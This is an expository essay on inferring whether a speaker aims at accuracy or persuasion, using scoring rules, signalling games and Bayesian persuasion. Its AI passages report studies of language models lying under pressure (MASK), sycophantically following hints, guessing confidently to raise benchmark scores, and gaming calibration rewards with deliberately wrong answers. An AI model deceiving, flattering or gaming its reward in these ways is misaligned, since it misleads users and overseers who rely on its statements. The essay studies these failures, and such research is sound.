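# Inferring a communicator's objective: accuracy, persuasion and other targets

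## What does it mean for a speaker to be optimising for something?

Inferring a communicator's objective means working out what a person, an organisation or an AI system is trying to achieve from what it says. Some communicators want their audience to have true beliefs. Others want to make a sale, win a vote or be liked, and an AI system may give whatever answer earns the best score from the person or program that grades it. Even when the facts are the same, communicators with different aims will differ in what they mention, omit or invent, and in how confidently they state it. An audience normally sees only the statements, so it has to infer the aim from them.

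A communicator's *objective* is the result for which some process selects its statements. It explains why the communicator said one thing rather than another. With an *accuracy objective*, the result is an audience whose beliefs are as close as possible to the truth. With a *persuasion objective*, it is an audience that holds a particular belief or takes a particular action, whatever the truth is. A communicator can have an objective without planning to deceive, or planning at all, because the selection process can be outside the speaker's mind.

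### Where objectives come from

Conscious intent is the familiar origin. A lobbyist decides what the minister ought to think and picks the figures to suit.

Incentives can also give speakers an objective that nobody chose. Suppose a publisher owns fifty health newsletters and each year closes the ones that lost subscribers. After ten years, the newsletters still running will mostly be those whose claims attract subscribers. Attracting subscribers is by then their objective, even if the writers believe everything they print and have never thought about subscriber numbers. Artiga and Paternotte (2017) take a similar approach to animal signals in *Deception*, where they define deceptive states by their function, which is to cause misinformative states, rather than by the animal's intentions.

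An AI language model gets its objective from training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method in which developers teach a model to answer questions, fit a second "reward model" to people's preferences between answers, and then adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second. A newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the reward model with a check on whether the answer is right. Both methods push the model towards outputs that a grader scores highly, as *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) says of reinforcement learning in general. The grader's score is only a stand-in for what people want, so the model can learn a different objective from the one its developers intended.

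Such a model would have the same objective, in the sense defined above, whether or not it reasons explicitly about its score. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when training favours explicit reasoning about reward and when it favours habits that earn reward without such reasoning.

The survey *AI Deception* (2023) defines deception without referring to intentions. Under its definition, a system behaves deceptively when it systematically causes false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. "Systematically" excludes false beliefs that arise by coincidence. The definition is meant to meet an objection some philosophers will raise, that deception, at least, needs an intention to produce false beliefs, and that nobody knows whether AI systems have intentions. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, similarly use "effective intent" to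 mean the outcomes a system in fact prioritises.

This way of talking makes it easy to read an objective into any regular pattern. From 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and curled tails. A visitor who saw the ears would have learned nothing about what Belyaev was selecting for. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, retell the story because they found the same thing in language models. They trained a small model on four-option arithmetic questions, each with a hint such as "Another person suggested D", and rewarded it only for correct answers. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. They then tested every model on 512 questions with wrong hints. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the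 time followed almost every wrong hint, while those trained with less accurate hints or none hardly responded to the wrong hints.

The mathematics behind this comes from evolutionary biology, where it goes by the name of the Price equation. Give each output a score s for how strongly it shows some trait, and let ω be the factor by which one training step multiplies that output's probability. The change in the trait's average level is then

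ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

the covariance of the two. A trait spreads if it tends to occur in outputs that training makes more probable, whether or not the reward depends on it. In the hint experiment the reason is easy to see, since a hint that is right half the time beats a random guess among four options. An observer who met only the finished models would probably have called them *sycophantic*, meaning that they agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, and might have concluded that they were built to win approval. But approval had earned them nothing.

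### Objective, belief and competence

A false statement is weak evidence of a bad objective, because ignorance and sincere bias also produce false statements. The textbook *Inferring and Explaining* describes a philosopher who believes everything he writes in a letter of recommendation for a friend in psychology. He has watched the friend teach small advanced classes but never the large introductory ones. He also lacks the training to tell whether the friend's research ideas are original, commonplace or long discredited, and he likes the friend. Any of these could make the letter wrong even though he is aiming only at the truth.

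A letter coloured by friendship can be hard to tell apart from one the writer has slanted on purpose. Bias affects what the speaker believes, while the objective affects what the speaker says given those beliefs. Competence is a third factor, which determines how accurate the beliefs are to begin with.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured this separation in AI systems in *The MASK Benchmark*. They asked a model about a fact neutrally several times and took a consistent answer as its belief. They then put the model in a situation that gave it a reason to misstate the fact, such as a request for a press release. They counted the model as inaccurate if its belief differed from the truth, and as lying if its statement differed from its belief. Across 27 models from early 2025 or before, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but,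 if anything, less honest (−0.60).

The method counts only explicit falsehoods, so a model that misleads by leaving things out will pass as honest. It also assumes that the model's answer to the neutral question reflects what it takes to be true, which fails if the model's objective shapes its answers to neutral questions too. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states more generally that honesty has no workable definition where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses as true.

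### Lying, misleading and bullshit

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie: a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. Whether a statement is a lie therefore depends on what the speaker believes, not on the facts. Someone who announces that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and believes it, is not lying even if there are none. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, thinking this is false. The comrade happens to be there, but the prisoner has still lied.

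A speaker can also mislead with the truth. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers truthfully that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, but does not mention that she went on a date with him last night. Philosophers call such a statement a *palter*, and fact-checking it would reveal no error.

A speaker can also do the opposite of what Mary does. If he knows that the listener distrusts him, he may say something false so that the listener disbelieves it and ends up with the truth. His objective is accuracy, even though his statement is false. So checking whether each statement is true will not reveal the speaker's objective.

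Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* (1988) identifies the essence of bullshit as "indifference to how things really are". A liar has to keep track of the truth to steer people away from it, but a bullshitter does not, and what he says may be correct. He hides his purpose by appearing to describe the world when he is really doing something else, such as making himself look patriotic.

Frankfurt first presented lying and bullshit as distinct, but later allowed that an advertiser who says whatever sells, and happens to know that it is false, is doing both. *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars* (Stokke and Fallis, 2025) suggests that a speaker is not guided by the truth if he would say the same thing, for the same reason, whether or not he believed it. In its example, Louise wants to sell an umbrella to a man on his way to Chicago and tells him, against her own belief, that it always rains there at this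 time of year. She would have said the same thing to make the sale if she had believed it. Jerry, who gets out of a dinner by inventing a prior engagement with his mother, is an ordinary liar, because if the engagement had been real, he would have mentioned it for that reason. Stokke and Fallis are tentative about this, having earlier argued that liars like Louise are not bullshitting. For inferring a speaker's objective, though, it is more useful to know what he would have said if his beliefs had been different than to know whether he counts as a bullshitter. One can partly check this with an AI system, and Liang and colleagues build an index of indifference to truth by comparing a model's claims with the probabilities it assigns to them.

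### A model of how speakers choose

Reasoning from statements back to the world, or to the speaker, runs on Bayes' rule. In its simplest form,

odds after hearing the statement = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the statement if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is. Say a diner thinks it an even bet that the fish is fresh. The waiter recommends it on 80% of evenings when it is fresh and on 20% when it is not. The ratio is 4, so a recommendation moves the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, or an 80% chance of fresh fish. Now suppose the manager has told the waiter to get rid of the fish regardless. The recommendation is equally probable either way, the ratio is 1, and the diner should learn nothing from it. How much a statement is worth as evidence depends on the objective of whoever makes it.

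To put numbers on this, one needs a model of what a speaker with a given objective would say. The most common one comes from the Rational Speech Act framework, in which speakers and listeners reason about each other. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, build it up from a *literal listener*, who takes words at face value: this listener rules out every state of the world in which the utterance would be false and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. The speaker anticipates that listener. In state s, the speaker picks utterance u with probability

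P(u | s) ∝ exp(α · U(u, s)).

U is the *utility*, a number representing how well the utterance serves the speaker's objective in that state. α measures how reliably the speaker chooses the utterance with the highest utility. When α is zero, the speaker chooses at random, and as α grows, the speaker gets closer to always choosing that utterance.

Scontras and colleagues illustrate this with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and a speaker who may use one word to pick one out. If all words take the same effort, an informative speaker's utility is the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener gives to the right object. For the blue circle, that probability is 1 after "circle" and 1/2 after "blue". The speaker therefore says "circle" twice as often as "blue" when α = 1, and sixteen times as often when α = 4. A more sophisticated listener who hears "blue" reasons that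 a speaker who meant the circle would more probably have said "circle" and, if α = 1, puts 60% on the blue square instead of 50%.

The objective enters through U, and changing the objective means changing that one term. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, give a persuader the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener assigns to the state the persuader *wants* believed, whether or not it is the true one. Real speakers may care about both, so they add the two:

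U = U(inform) + β · U(persuade).

β is the *persuasion weight*. When β is zero, the speaker only informs. A false statement would make the literal listener assign zero probability to the true state, and the penalty in the informing term would be infinite, so a speaker with this objective persuades by choosing among true statements.

The formula describes a pattern of choice and does not require anyone to calculate, so it can describe both the lobbyist and the newsletters that survived the publisher's cuts.

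### The reviewer

Suppose a reviewer has tested a device many times, and it worked in 60% of the trials. The reviewer has the whole record, but the readers do not. Each day, the reviewer truthfully publishes the result of one trial.

An *informer*, a reviewer with an accuracy objective, would report successes and failures roughly in proportion to how often they happened, for instance by choosing each day's trial at random. A *persuader* who wants readers to think well of the device would report a success every day. A persuader can be sincere. For example, a manufacturer that sends new devices only to reviewers whose posts sell them may end up with a reviewer who honestly regards each failure as a fluke not worth posting about.

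Neither reviewer ever publishes a false result, and on many days the two publish the same thing, so a single report is weak evidence of which reviewer wrote it. Their reports differ in pattern over time, and a reader can apply Bayes' rule to a series of them to calculate the odds that one reviewer or the other wrote it.

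## What does a speaker aiming at accuracy say?

To calculate those odds, the reader has to know what a speaker with each objective would say. Much of the theory for the accuracy objective comes from people who evaluate forecasts, such as meteorologists who need to score "a 30% chance of rain" once the day is over.

### Why honest reporting scores best

A *scoring rule* gives a forecaster a penalty that depends on the probability she stated and on what then happened. The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the two, with the outcome counting as 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. Suppose the forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 0.3. Her expected penalty depends on what she reports:

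| Report | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.70 |

No other report does better than 0.3 either. If she believes p and reports q, her expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right measures how uncertain she is, and nothing she says can change it. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when q = p.

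*Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) defines a rule as *proper* if the honest report has the lowest expected penalty, and as *strictly proper* if every other report has a higher one. Some rules that look sensible are not proper. If the penalty were the plain difference instead of its square, the forecaster's expected penalty would be 0.42 for honestly saying 0.3 and only 0.30 for saying 0, so her best report would be that it will certainly stay dry. The other well-known proper rule is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It is also the utility of the informative speaker in the Rational Speech Act model.

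All this assumes that the forecaster cares only about her expected score. If the score is paid in money, *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) points to two further assumptions: that she is neutral about risk, and that money is worth the same to her whatever happens. A cautious forecaster would shade her reports towards 50%, where the Brier penalty is 0.25 whatever the outcome. A farmer who needs money most in a drought would overstate the chance of one. Paying in chances to win a fixed prize corrects the distortion from caution but not the farmer's. Neither scheme ensures accurate reports from a forecaster who cares more about her reputation than her score.

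### The patterns that accuracy predicts

One result of aiming at accuracy is *calibration*. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the statistician A. P. Dawid's definition: it rains on about 30% of the days when a forecaster says 30%, and likewise for every other number. Any mismatch worsens the forecaster's score. If it rained on half the days when she said 30%, she could reduce her average daily penalty by 0.04 by saying 50% instead.

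Calibrated forecasters can differ in accuracy, so someone aiming at accuracy has a reason to find things out as well as to report them honestly. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, with an average penalty of 0.21. A colleague who studies the clouds may be able to divide the same days into two equal groups, one with a 10% chance of rain and one with a 50% chance. If he forecasts those chances, he is also calibrated, but his average penalty is 0.17.

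The same reasoning applies to everything else the speaker knew. If her forecasts ran ten points too high on Mondays, she could have subtracted ten. An accurate speaker's errors should therefore be impossible to forecast from the information she had at the time:

E[outcome − report | what she knew] = 0.

Her changes of mind should be unpredictable as well, because if she expects to say 50% tomorrow, she should say 50% today. Both predictions assume that she makes good use of what she knows. A sincere forecaster who consistently misjudges Mondays will still make predictable errors, and so may one who gives single-number estimates and considers underestimates worse than overestimates.

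A speaker aiming at accuracy also has no preference about which way the evidence points. Suppose the device under review works 60% of the time, but some readers think the figure is 80% and others think it is 40%. Both groups are off by 0.2, and correcting either one reduces its squared error by 0.04, so the reviewer has as much reason to publish a failure as a success. The truth doesn't depend on who is asking, so the reviewer should give the manufacturer and the customer the same probability, even if one of them needs more explanation.

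Finally, a speaker who does not know should say so. Someone with no idea of a stranger's birthday could report a probability of 1/365 for every date, but in ordinary conversation they would say "I don't know".

### When a blank scores nothing

Many exams give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, and a blank scores zero, so even a guess with a one-in-365 chance of being right is worth making. Accuracy is still the target in a sense, but it is measured by the number of right answers, so "I don't know" is never the best answer.

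Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that this is why language models still state falsehoods confidently. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different dates, all wrong. Of ten popular tests of language models they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might rate it below an answer with factual errors. On nearly all of these tests, a model that always guesses will score higher than one that has the same knowledge but admits uncertainty. If developers keep whatever raises the scores, they select for guessing, much as the publisher selected newsletters that attract subscribers.

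*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which Kalai and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. Both models answered the questions first with no information about how answers would be marked, and then with an instruction always to make their best guess.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
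|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, marking not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, marking not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the first run, o4-mini scores higher on the usual measure, but a penalty of less than a tenth of a point per error would reverse the order. On the second run, the two models are nearly indistinguishable. They seem to have about the same knowledge, and the large difference on the first run came from their responses when they lacked the answer.

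Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state a penalty for errors in the question itself. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. A penalty of 1 makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. They tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined to answer more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough: with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero and would have done better to say "I don't know" every time.

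GPT-5 made fewer errors when it answered each question twice and withheld its answer if the two disagreed. Under ordinary marking, this method lowered its score from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When each error lost a point, the method raised the score from 0.05 to 0.28.

The argument about marking explains why guessing survives. Kalai and colleagues trace the errors themselves to *pretraining*, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining uses the logarithmic score, so the model tends to become calibrated about what text comes next, but it can still invent facts. They expect a model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong if a fifth of the birthdays in its training text appear only once. Later training could teach the model to abstain in such cases. Measuring how much the marking matters at that stage requires training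 the same model under different marking rules.

### Training on a different mark

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Its training material was 20,000 questions from a set called HotpotQA, each accompanied by paragraphs to read, and for many questions they had removed paragraphs needed for the answer. One copy of the model earned a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Another had to state a confidence q along with its answer, and its reward was

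correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 or 0. This is the ordinary mark minus the Brier penalty.

The average gap between the models' stated confidence and the share of answers that were right was 0.37 for the first copy and 0.03 for the second, with almost the same accuracy (63.0% and 62.1%). In a similar experiment on mathematics, the gap fell from 0.26 to 0.10. On six sets of unfamiliar questions, the two HotpotQA copies had gaps of 0.46 and 0.21, compared with 0.40 for the original model before either kind of training, so right-or-wrong marking had made calibration worse outside the training material. But it cannot be the only cause of overconfidence, because the original model had a larger gap on HotpotQA itself (0.53) than either copy.

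The first term in the reward is essential. A model that states its confidence honestly has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p², so it does best by finding the answer most likely to be right. Without the first term, the expected reward is −p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0 or 1. The model can then get the maximum reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. When Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model with the Brier score alone in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets.

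They also tried keeping the first term and doubling the Brier penalty. The expected reward for an honest attempt is then p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half, so on hard questions a deliberately wrong answer earns a higher expected reward. On a version of HotpotQA, accuracy fell from 21.0% to 9.6% on the hard questions and from 62.7% to 53.0% on the easy ones. Accuracy fell to zero on one mathematics set and hardly changed on another. Some of the answers were "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. The same model had answered many more of the questions correctly under ordinary marking, so these apparent admissions of ignorance may not all be honest.

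Speakers trained under different scoring rules can report different levels of confidence, even when the rules have the same optimal report. Tan and colleagues compared several strictly proper rewards, some of which penalize overconfidence more and others underconfidence. Honest confidence is optimal under all of them, but a trained model only gets near the optimum, and in most of the experiments it erred in the direction that was penalized less. Models trained with right-or-wrong marking were the most overconfident.

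A developer can also write down one objective but train a model on a different one. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) wanted a single model that would follow whatever confidence threshold the user put in the question. An earlier attempt had penalized wrong answers by t/(1 − t), where t is the threshold, but the model ignored it. He and colleagues traced this to the training algorithm, which samples several answers to each question and rescales their rewards by how widely the rewards vary. In most cases, this rescaling removed the effect of the penalty's size. If half the answers are right and half are wrong, for example, the rescaled rewards are +1 and −1 whether the penalty for an error is one point or nine.

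They removed the rescaling and adjusted the rewards to keep training stable. As the requested threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the new model declined to answer rose from 19% to about 49%. Its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. The model did worst on obscure facts. On a set where it knew fewer than 5% of the answers, it missed its targets by 38 percentage points on average.

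### Which truths to tell

Using a scoring rule requires that someone has already chosen the question. Most speakers have to choose it themselves, and they don't have time to say everything that is true. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, give the example of a friend about to step into a busy street. A speaker who only wants to reduce the friend's uncertainty about the world has no more reason to mention an oncoming car than a passing cloud.

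Researchers explored the problem with simulated speakers. A listener has to pick one of three coloured shapes, drawn from a set of nine. Each is worth the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. Only the speaker knows these values. The speaker may send one message, such as "green is worth 2", and the listener believes it.

A speaker who cared only about the listener's beliefs chose true messages at random, and the listener earned 0.54 on average. A speaker who maximised the listener's expected earnings mentioned only features that mattered for the choice, and the listener earned 1.28. But only 36% of this speaker's messages were true. For example, if the best option was a circle and circles were worth 1, it could help to say they were worth 2. The exaggeration did harm later, when the listener used the same message to choose among other shapes and earned 0.52, slightly less than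 the truthful speaker's listener.

When the speaker had to prepare the listener for all nine shapes at once, the share of true messages rose to 53%, and the listener earned an average of 0.95 over all the possible choices. When Sumers and colleagues made the speaker always choose the best message, it sent only true ones and the listener earned 1.28. True messages helped the listener more because the listener would use the information for many decisions. These simulations used a single message and a listener who trusted the speaker completely. A listener who expected exaggeration would allow for it.

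So usefulness cannot simply replace accuracy as the objective, at least for a speaker who looks only at the next decision. One way to combine them is to give each question i a weight wᵢ for how much the listener's decision depends on it, and to add up the penalties:

total penalty = Σ wᵢ (qᵢ − outcomeᵢ)².

Each term is still a Brier score, so misreporting an answer is never worthwhile under any positive weights. The weights only determine which answers are worth giving first. In the street, the weight on "is a car coming?" is very large, and the weight on the question about the cloud is close to zero.

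The weights also affect what an observer can infer from an omission. A reviewer aiming at accuracy would leave out the colour of the device's box, because hardly any buyer's decision depends on it, but would not leave out the failures over a long series of reports. To tell these two kinds of omission apart, the observer needs to know what the audience was trying to decide.

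## What does a speaker aiming at persuasion say?

A persuader also has to choose which truths to tell, but he chooses them for their effect on the audience. Most audiences know that a salesman wants a sale and discount what he says, so he needs to say things that will persuade them anyway. Economists study this as a game between a speaker who knows something the listener doesn't and a listener who knows what the speaker wants. The speaker's best strategy depends largely on what the listener can check.

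### When the listener can check nothing

A homeowner asks a roofer how much of her roof needs replacing. Before he looks, every figure from 0% to 100% is equally likely. She wants to replace exactly the damaged part. He would like her to replace five percentage points more, and she knows it. Economists call his answer *cheap talk* because he can name any figure without penalty and she cannot climb up to check it.

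Exact figures will not work here. If she took them at face value, he would add five points. If she then subtracted five, he would add ten, and so on without end. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, looked for equilibria, meaning situations in which neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone. They proved that in every equilibrium the speaker in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The roofer can use at most three:

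| Roofer's message | Actual damage | Share she replaces |
|---|---|---|
| "A little" | 0–13% | 7% |
| "A fair amount" | 13–47% | 30% |
| "A lot" | 47–100% | 73% |

She replaces the percentage at the midpoint of the range, which is her best guess of the damage. Suppose the damage is 40%, so he would like her to replace 45%. If he says "a fair amount", she replaces 30%, which is 15 points less than he wants. If he says "a lot", she replaces 73%, which is 28 points more. He truthfully says "a fair amount" because even the smallest exaggeration available would take her further from 45%.

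The widths of the ranges follow from his bias, b, which is 0.05 here. At the boundary between two ranges, he must be indifferent between the two messages, so the share he wants her to replace must lie halfway between their midpoints. If the boundary is at t and the ranges below and above it have lengths L and L′, then

t + b = t + (L′ − L)/4, so L′ = L + 4b.

Each range is therefore 20 points wider than the one below it. N ranges need a total length of more than 2bN(N − 1), and only 1 is available. Three ranges can fit because they need more than 0.6, but four cannot because they would need more than 1.2. If his bias were 25 points or more, only one range would fit, and he could tell her nothing.

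The roofer's top range is four times as wide as his bottom one, so he is least precise when he makes the claim he most wants her to believe.

The roofer can use at most three ranges, but he may use fewer. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in a survey also called *Strategic Information Transmission*, point out that the game always has an equilibrium in which the listener responds to every message in the same way, and that theory alone does not settle which equilibrium people will reach. In laboratory versions of the game, people usually communicate more than the theory allows. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports that senders' messages were more informative, and that receivers relied on them more, than in even the most informative equilibrium. Minozzi and Woon (2019) found behaviour consistent with a simpler habit, in which senders exaggerate and receivers recognise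 this and adjust. In practice, the roofer might say 50% and the homeowner might take him to mean 40%.

A persuader can also be informative about things he has no stake in. A salesperson who earns the same commission on two products wants the customer to buy something, but has no reason to recommend the less suitable one. When Chung and Harbaugh tested this, recommendations made customers more likely to buy something. Customers who knew that the salesperson earned more on one product partly discounted a recommendation for it.

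### When the listener can check what she hears

Suppose now that the speaker can stay silent but cannot lie, because the listener can verify anything he tells her. Five car dealers each have one car with an official inspection certificate. The cars' grades are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and buyers will pay $1,000 per expected grade point. If all five dealers hid their certificates, every car would sell for $3,000, so the dealers with grades 4 and 5 would do better to show theirs. The remaining cars would then be worth $2,000 on average, so the dealer with grade 3 would show his certificate too. That would leave an average of $1,500, so the dealer with grade 2 would also show his. Only the dealer with grade 1 gains nothing by showing his certificate, so buyers conclude that any dealer who stays silent has a grade 1 car.

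Economists call this process *unravelling*. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the general result with an argument he credits to Sanford Grossman. A seller can always get what his product is worth by disclosing everything, so no seller accepts less. Buyers who reason correctly do not overpay on average, so if no seller gets less than his product is worth, none can get more.

The result needs several assumptions. Disclosure must be free, and buyers must know which way the seller's interests lie and draw the right conclusion from silence. They must also know what he has to disclose. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which real buyers seldom can. Suppose that half of all cars have never had an inspection and that buyers cannot tell which. Uninspected cars are worth $3,000 on average, and dealers with a 1 or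 a 2 can hide among them. If they do, a car without a certificate is worth

(0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) / 0.7 ≈ 2.57,

or about $2,570. A dealer with a 3 still shows his certificate, but a dealer with a 2 now gains by hiding it.

A seller can also withhold less favourable facts when the buyer's attention is limited. Milgrom considers a salesman with N facts about a product and a buyer who can take in only k of them. In equilibrium, the salesman reports the k most favourable. The buyer knows this, so she infers that none of the other facts is better than the worst one she heard, but she cannot tell how much worse they are.

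### Choosing what to find out

A persuader who must report everything he learns can still choose what to learn. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to be right, and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least one half. Both initially put this probability at 0.3. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which tests to order. The judge knows these choices, and the prosecutor must by law report the full result.

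With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect one, she convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants:

| Result | Guilty | Innocent | Chance of guilt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating | 30 | 30 | 50% | Convict |
| Clearing | 0 | 40 | 0% | Acquit |

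The judge convicts 60 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. He never lies or withholds a result, and she never makes an error of reasoning. The only constraint that Bayes' rule puts on him is that her beliefs must average out to the one she started with:

0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

For the same reason, he cannot win convictions in more than 60% of cases. Each conviction requires a belief in guilt of at least 0.5, and since the average belief is 0.3, it can be that high in at most 0.3/0.5 of cases.

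The judge gains nothing from the investigation. She gets 70 cases right (the 40 acquittals and half of the convictions), just as many as if she had acquitted everyone. Results that hurt the prosecutor's case are conclusive, while those that help it are only just strong enough to make her convict. If she had started with a 0.6 probability of guilt, she would have convicted anyway, so the prosecutor would have had no reason to investigate, whereas a speaker aiming at accuracy would still have wanted to know more.

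The prosecutor's power comes from committing to a method before he sees the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that such commitment is realistic for registered clinical trials, for schools that choose how coarsely to grade, and for companies that let customers try a limited version of a product. They also show that a persuader with less power to commit can't gain more than this, so 60% is an upper limit for a prosecutor who can hide results or lie about them.

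### When the listener does not know where a message came from

Most readers of an official report cannot be sure that its sponsor didn't interfere with it. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) gives the example of a national leader who wants a firm to invest as much as possible. The firm initially thinks the chance of a good economy is 50%. It will invest 2 units if it comes to think the chance is at least 75%, nothing if it thinks the chance is below 25%, and 1 unit in between. The leader publicly commissions a report from the central bank, but may secretly be able to dictate the result.

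If the bank is certain to be independent, the leader does best with a report that is right three times out of four. A good report raises the firm's belief to 75% and a bad one lowers it to 25%, which is just enough for the firm to make a small investment. The average investment is 1.5 units.

Suppose instead that there is a one-in-three chance that the leader dictates the result, in which case it is always "good". With the same design, a good report has a probability of 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 = 5/6 in a good economy and 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 = 1/2 in a bad one. Such a report raises the firm's belief to only 62.5%, too little for a large investment. The leader therefore has to commission a fully accurate report. A good report then has a probability of 1 in a good economy and 1/3 in a bad one, so it raises the firm's belief to exactly 75%.

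| Chance that the bank is independent | Leader's best report | Average investment | Firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right three times in four | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 2/3 | Fully accurate | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Just under 2/3 | None | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The firm earns more when it trusts the bank somewhat less, because the leader has to offer better information to be believed. But once trust falls just below two-thirds, even a fully accurate report cannot raise the firm's confidence to 75%, and the leader's gain from commissioning one disappears all at once. At every level of trust, the firm can fully believe a bad report, since a leader who dictated the result would never have chosen it.

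The listener may also be unsure whether the speaker knows anything. *Bayesian Bullshit* (Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra, 2024) adds this possibility to the cheap-talk game, mostly in a version with just two messages. Suppose the roofer can say only "a little" or "a lot". With a bias of five points, he switches to "a lot" at 40% damage, and the homeowner replaces 70% of the roof when she hears it. Now suppose that one roofer in five has not looked at the roof and always says "a lot" because he wants as large a job as possible. The homeowner allows for this and replaces only 63% when she hears "a lot". The message is now a smaller exaggeration, so roofers who have looked at the roof start using it at lower levels of damage. By the paper's formula, they now switch at 35%, which makes their messages less informative too.

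An ignorant roofer who wants as *small* a job as possible can help the homeowner. Suppose that informed roofers have a bias of 20 points. Without any ignorant ones, they would say "a lot" whenever the damage was above 10%. If one roofer in ten is ignorant and always says "a little", the homeowner responds to those words by replacing 24% of the roof instead of 5%, so informed roofers have less need to exaggerate. They now say "a lot" only when the damage is above 23%, and her average squared error falls by about 11%. In this model, whether bullshit is a greater enemy of the truth than lies, as Frankfurt claimed, depends on whether the bullshitter and the informed speaker are biased in the same direction.

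### What persuasion looks like from outside

In nearly all of these models, the persuader selects information rather than lying. The dealer hides a certificate, and the prosecutor picks a test. This is partly because the models leave little room for lying. Milgrom's salesman cannot misreport, and in cheap talk a word means whatever the listener has learned to infer from it. The prediction that persuaders select rather than lie therefore holds best when the listener might catch a lie and the speaker has plenty of true statements to choose from. If the listener is credulous and cannot check, the risk of being caught no longer gives the persuader a reason to stick to the truth.

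The facts a persuader omits tend to point the same way. Suppose the reviewer from the earlier example tests the device ten times, with six successes and four failures, and publishes six of the results. If he picked the six at random, the chance of leaving out exactly the four failures would be 1 in 210. A persuader with room for six would leave out those four every time. An observer who later obtained the whole record would have strong evidence of the reviewer's objective, even though every published result was correct.

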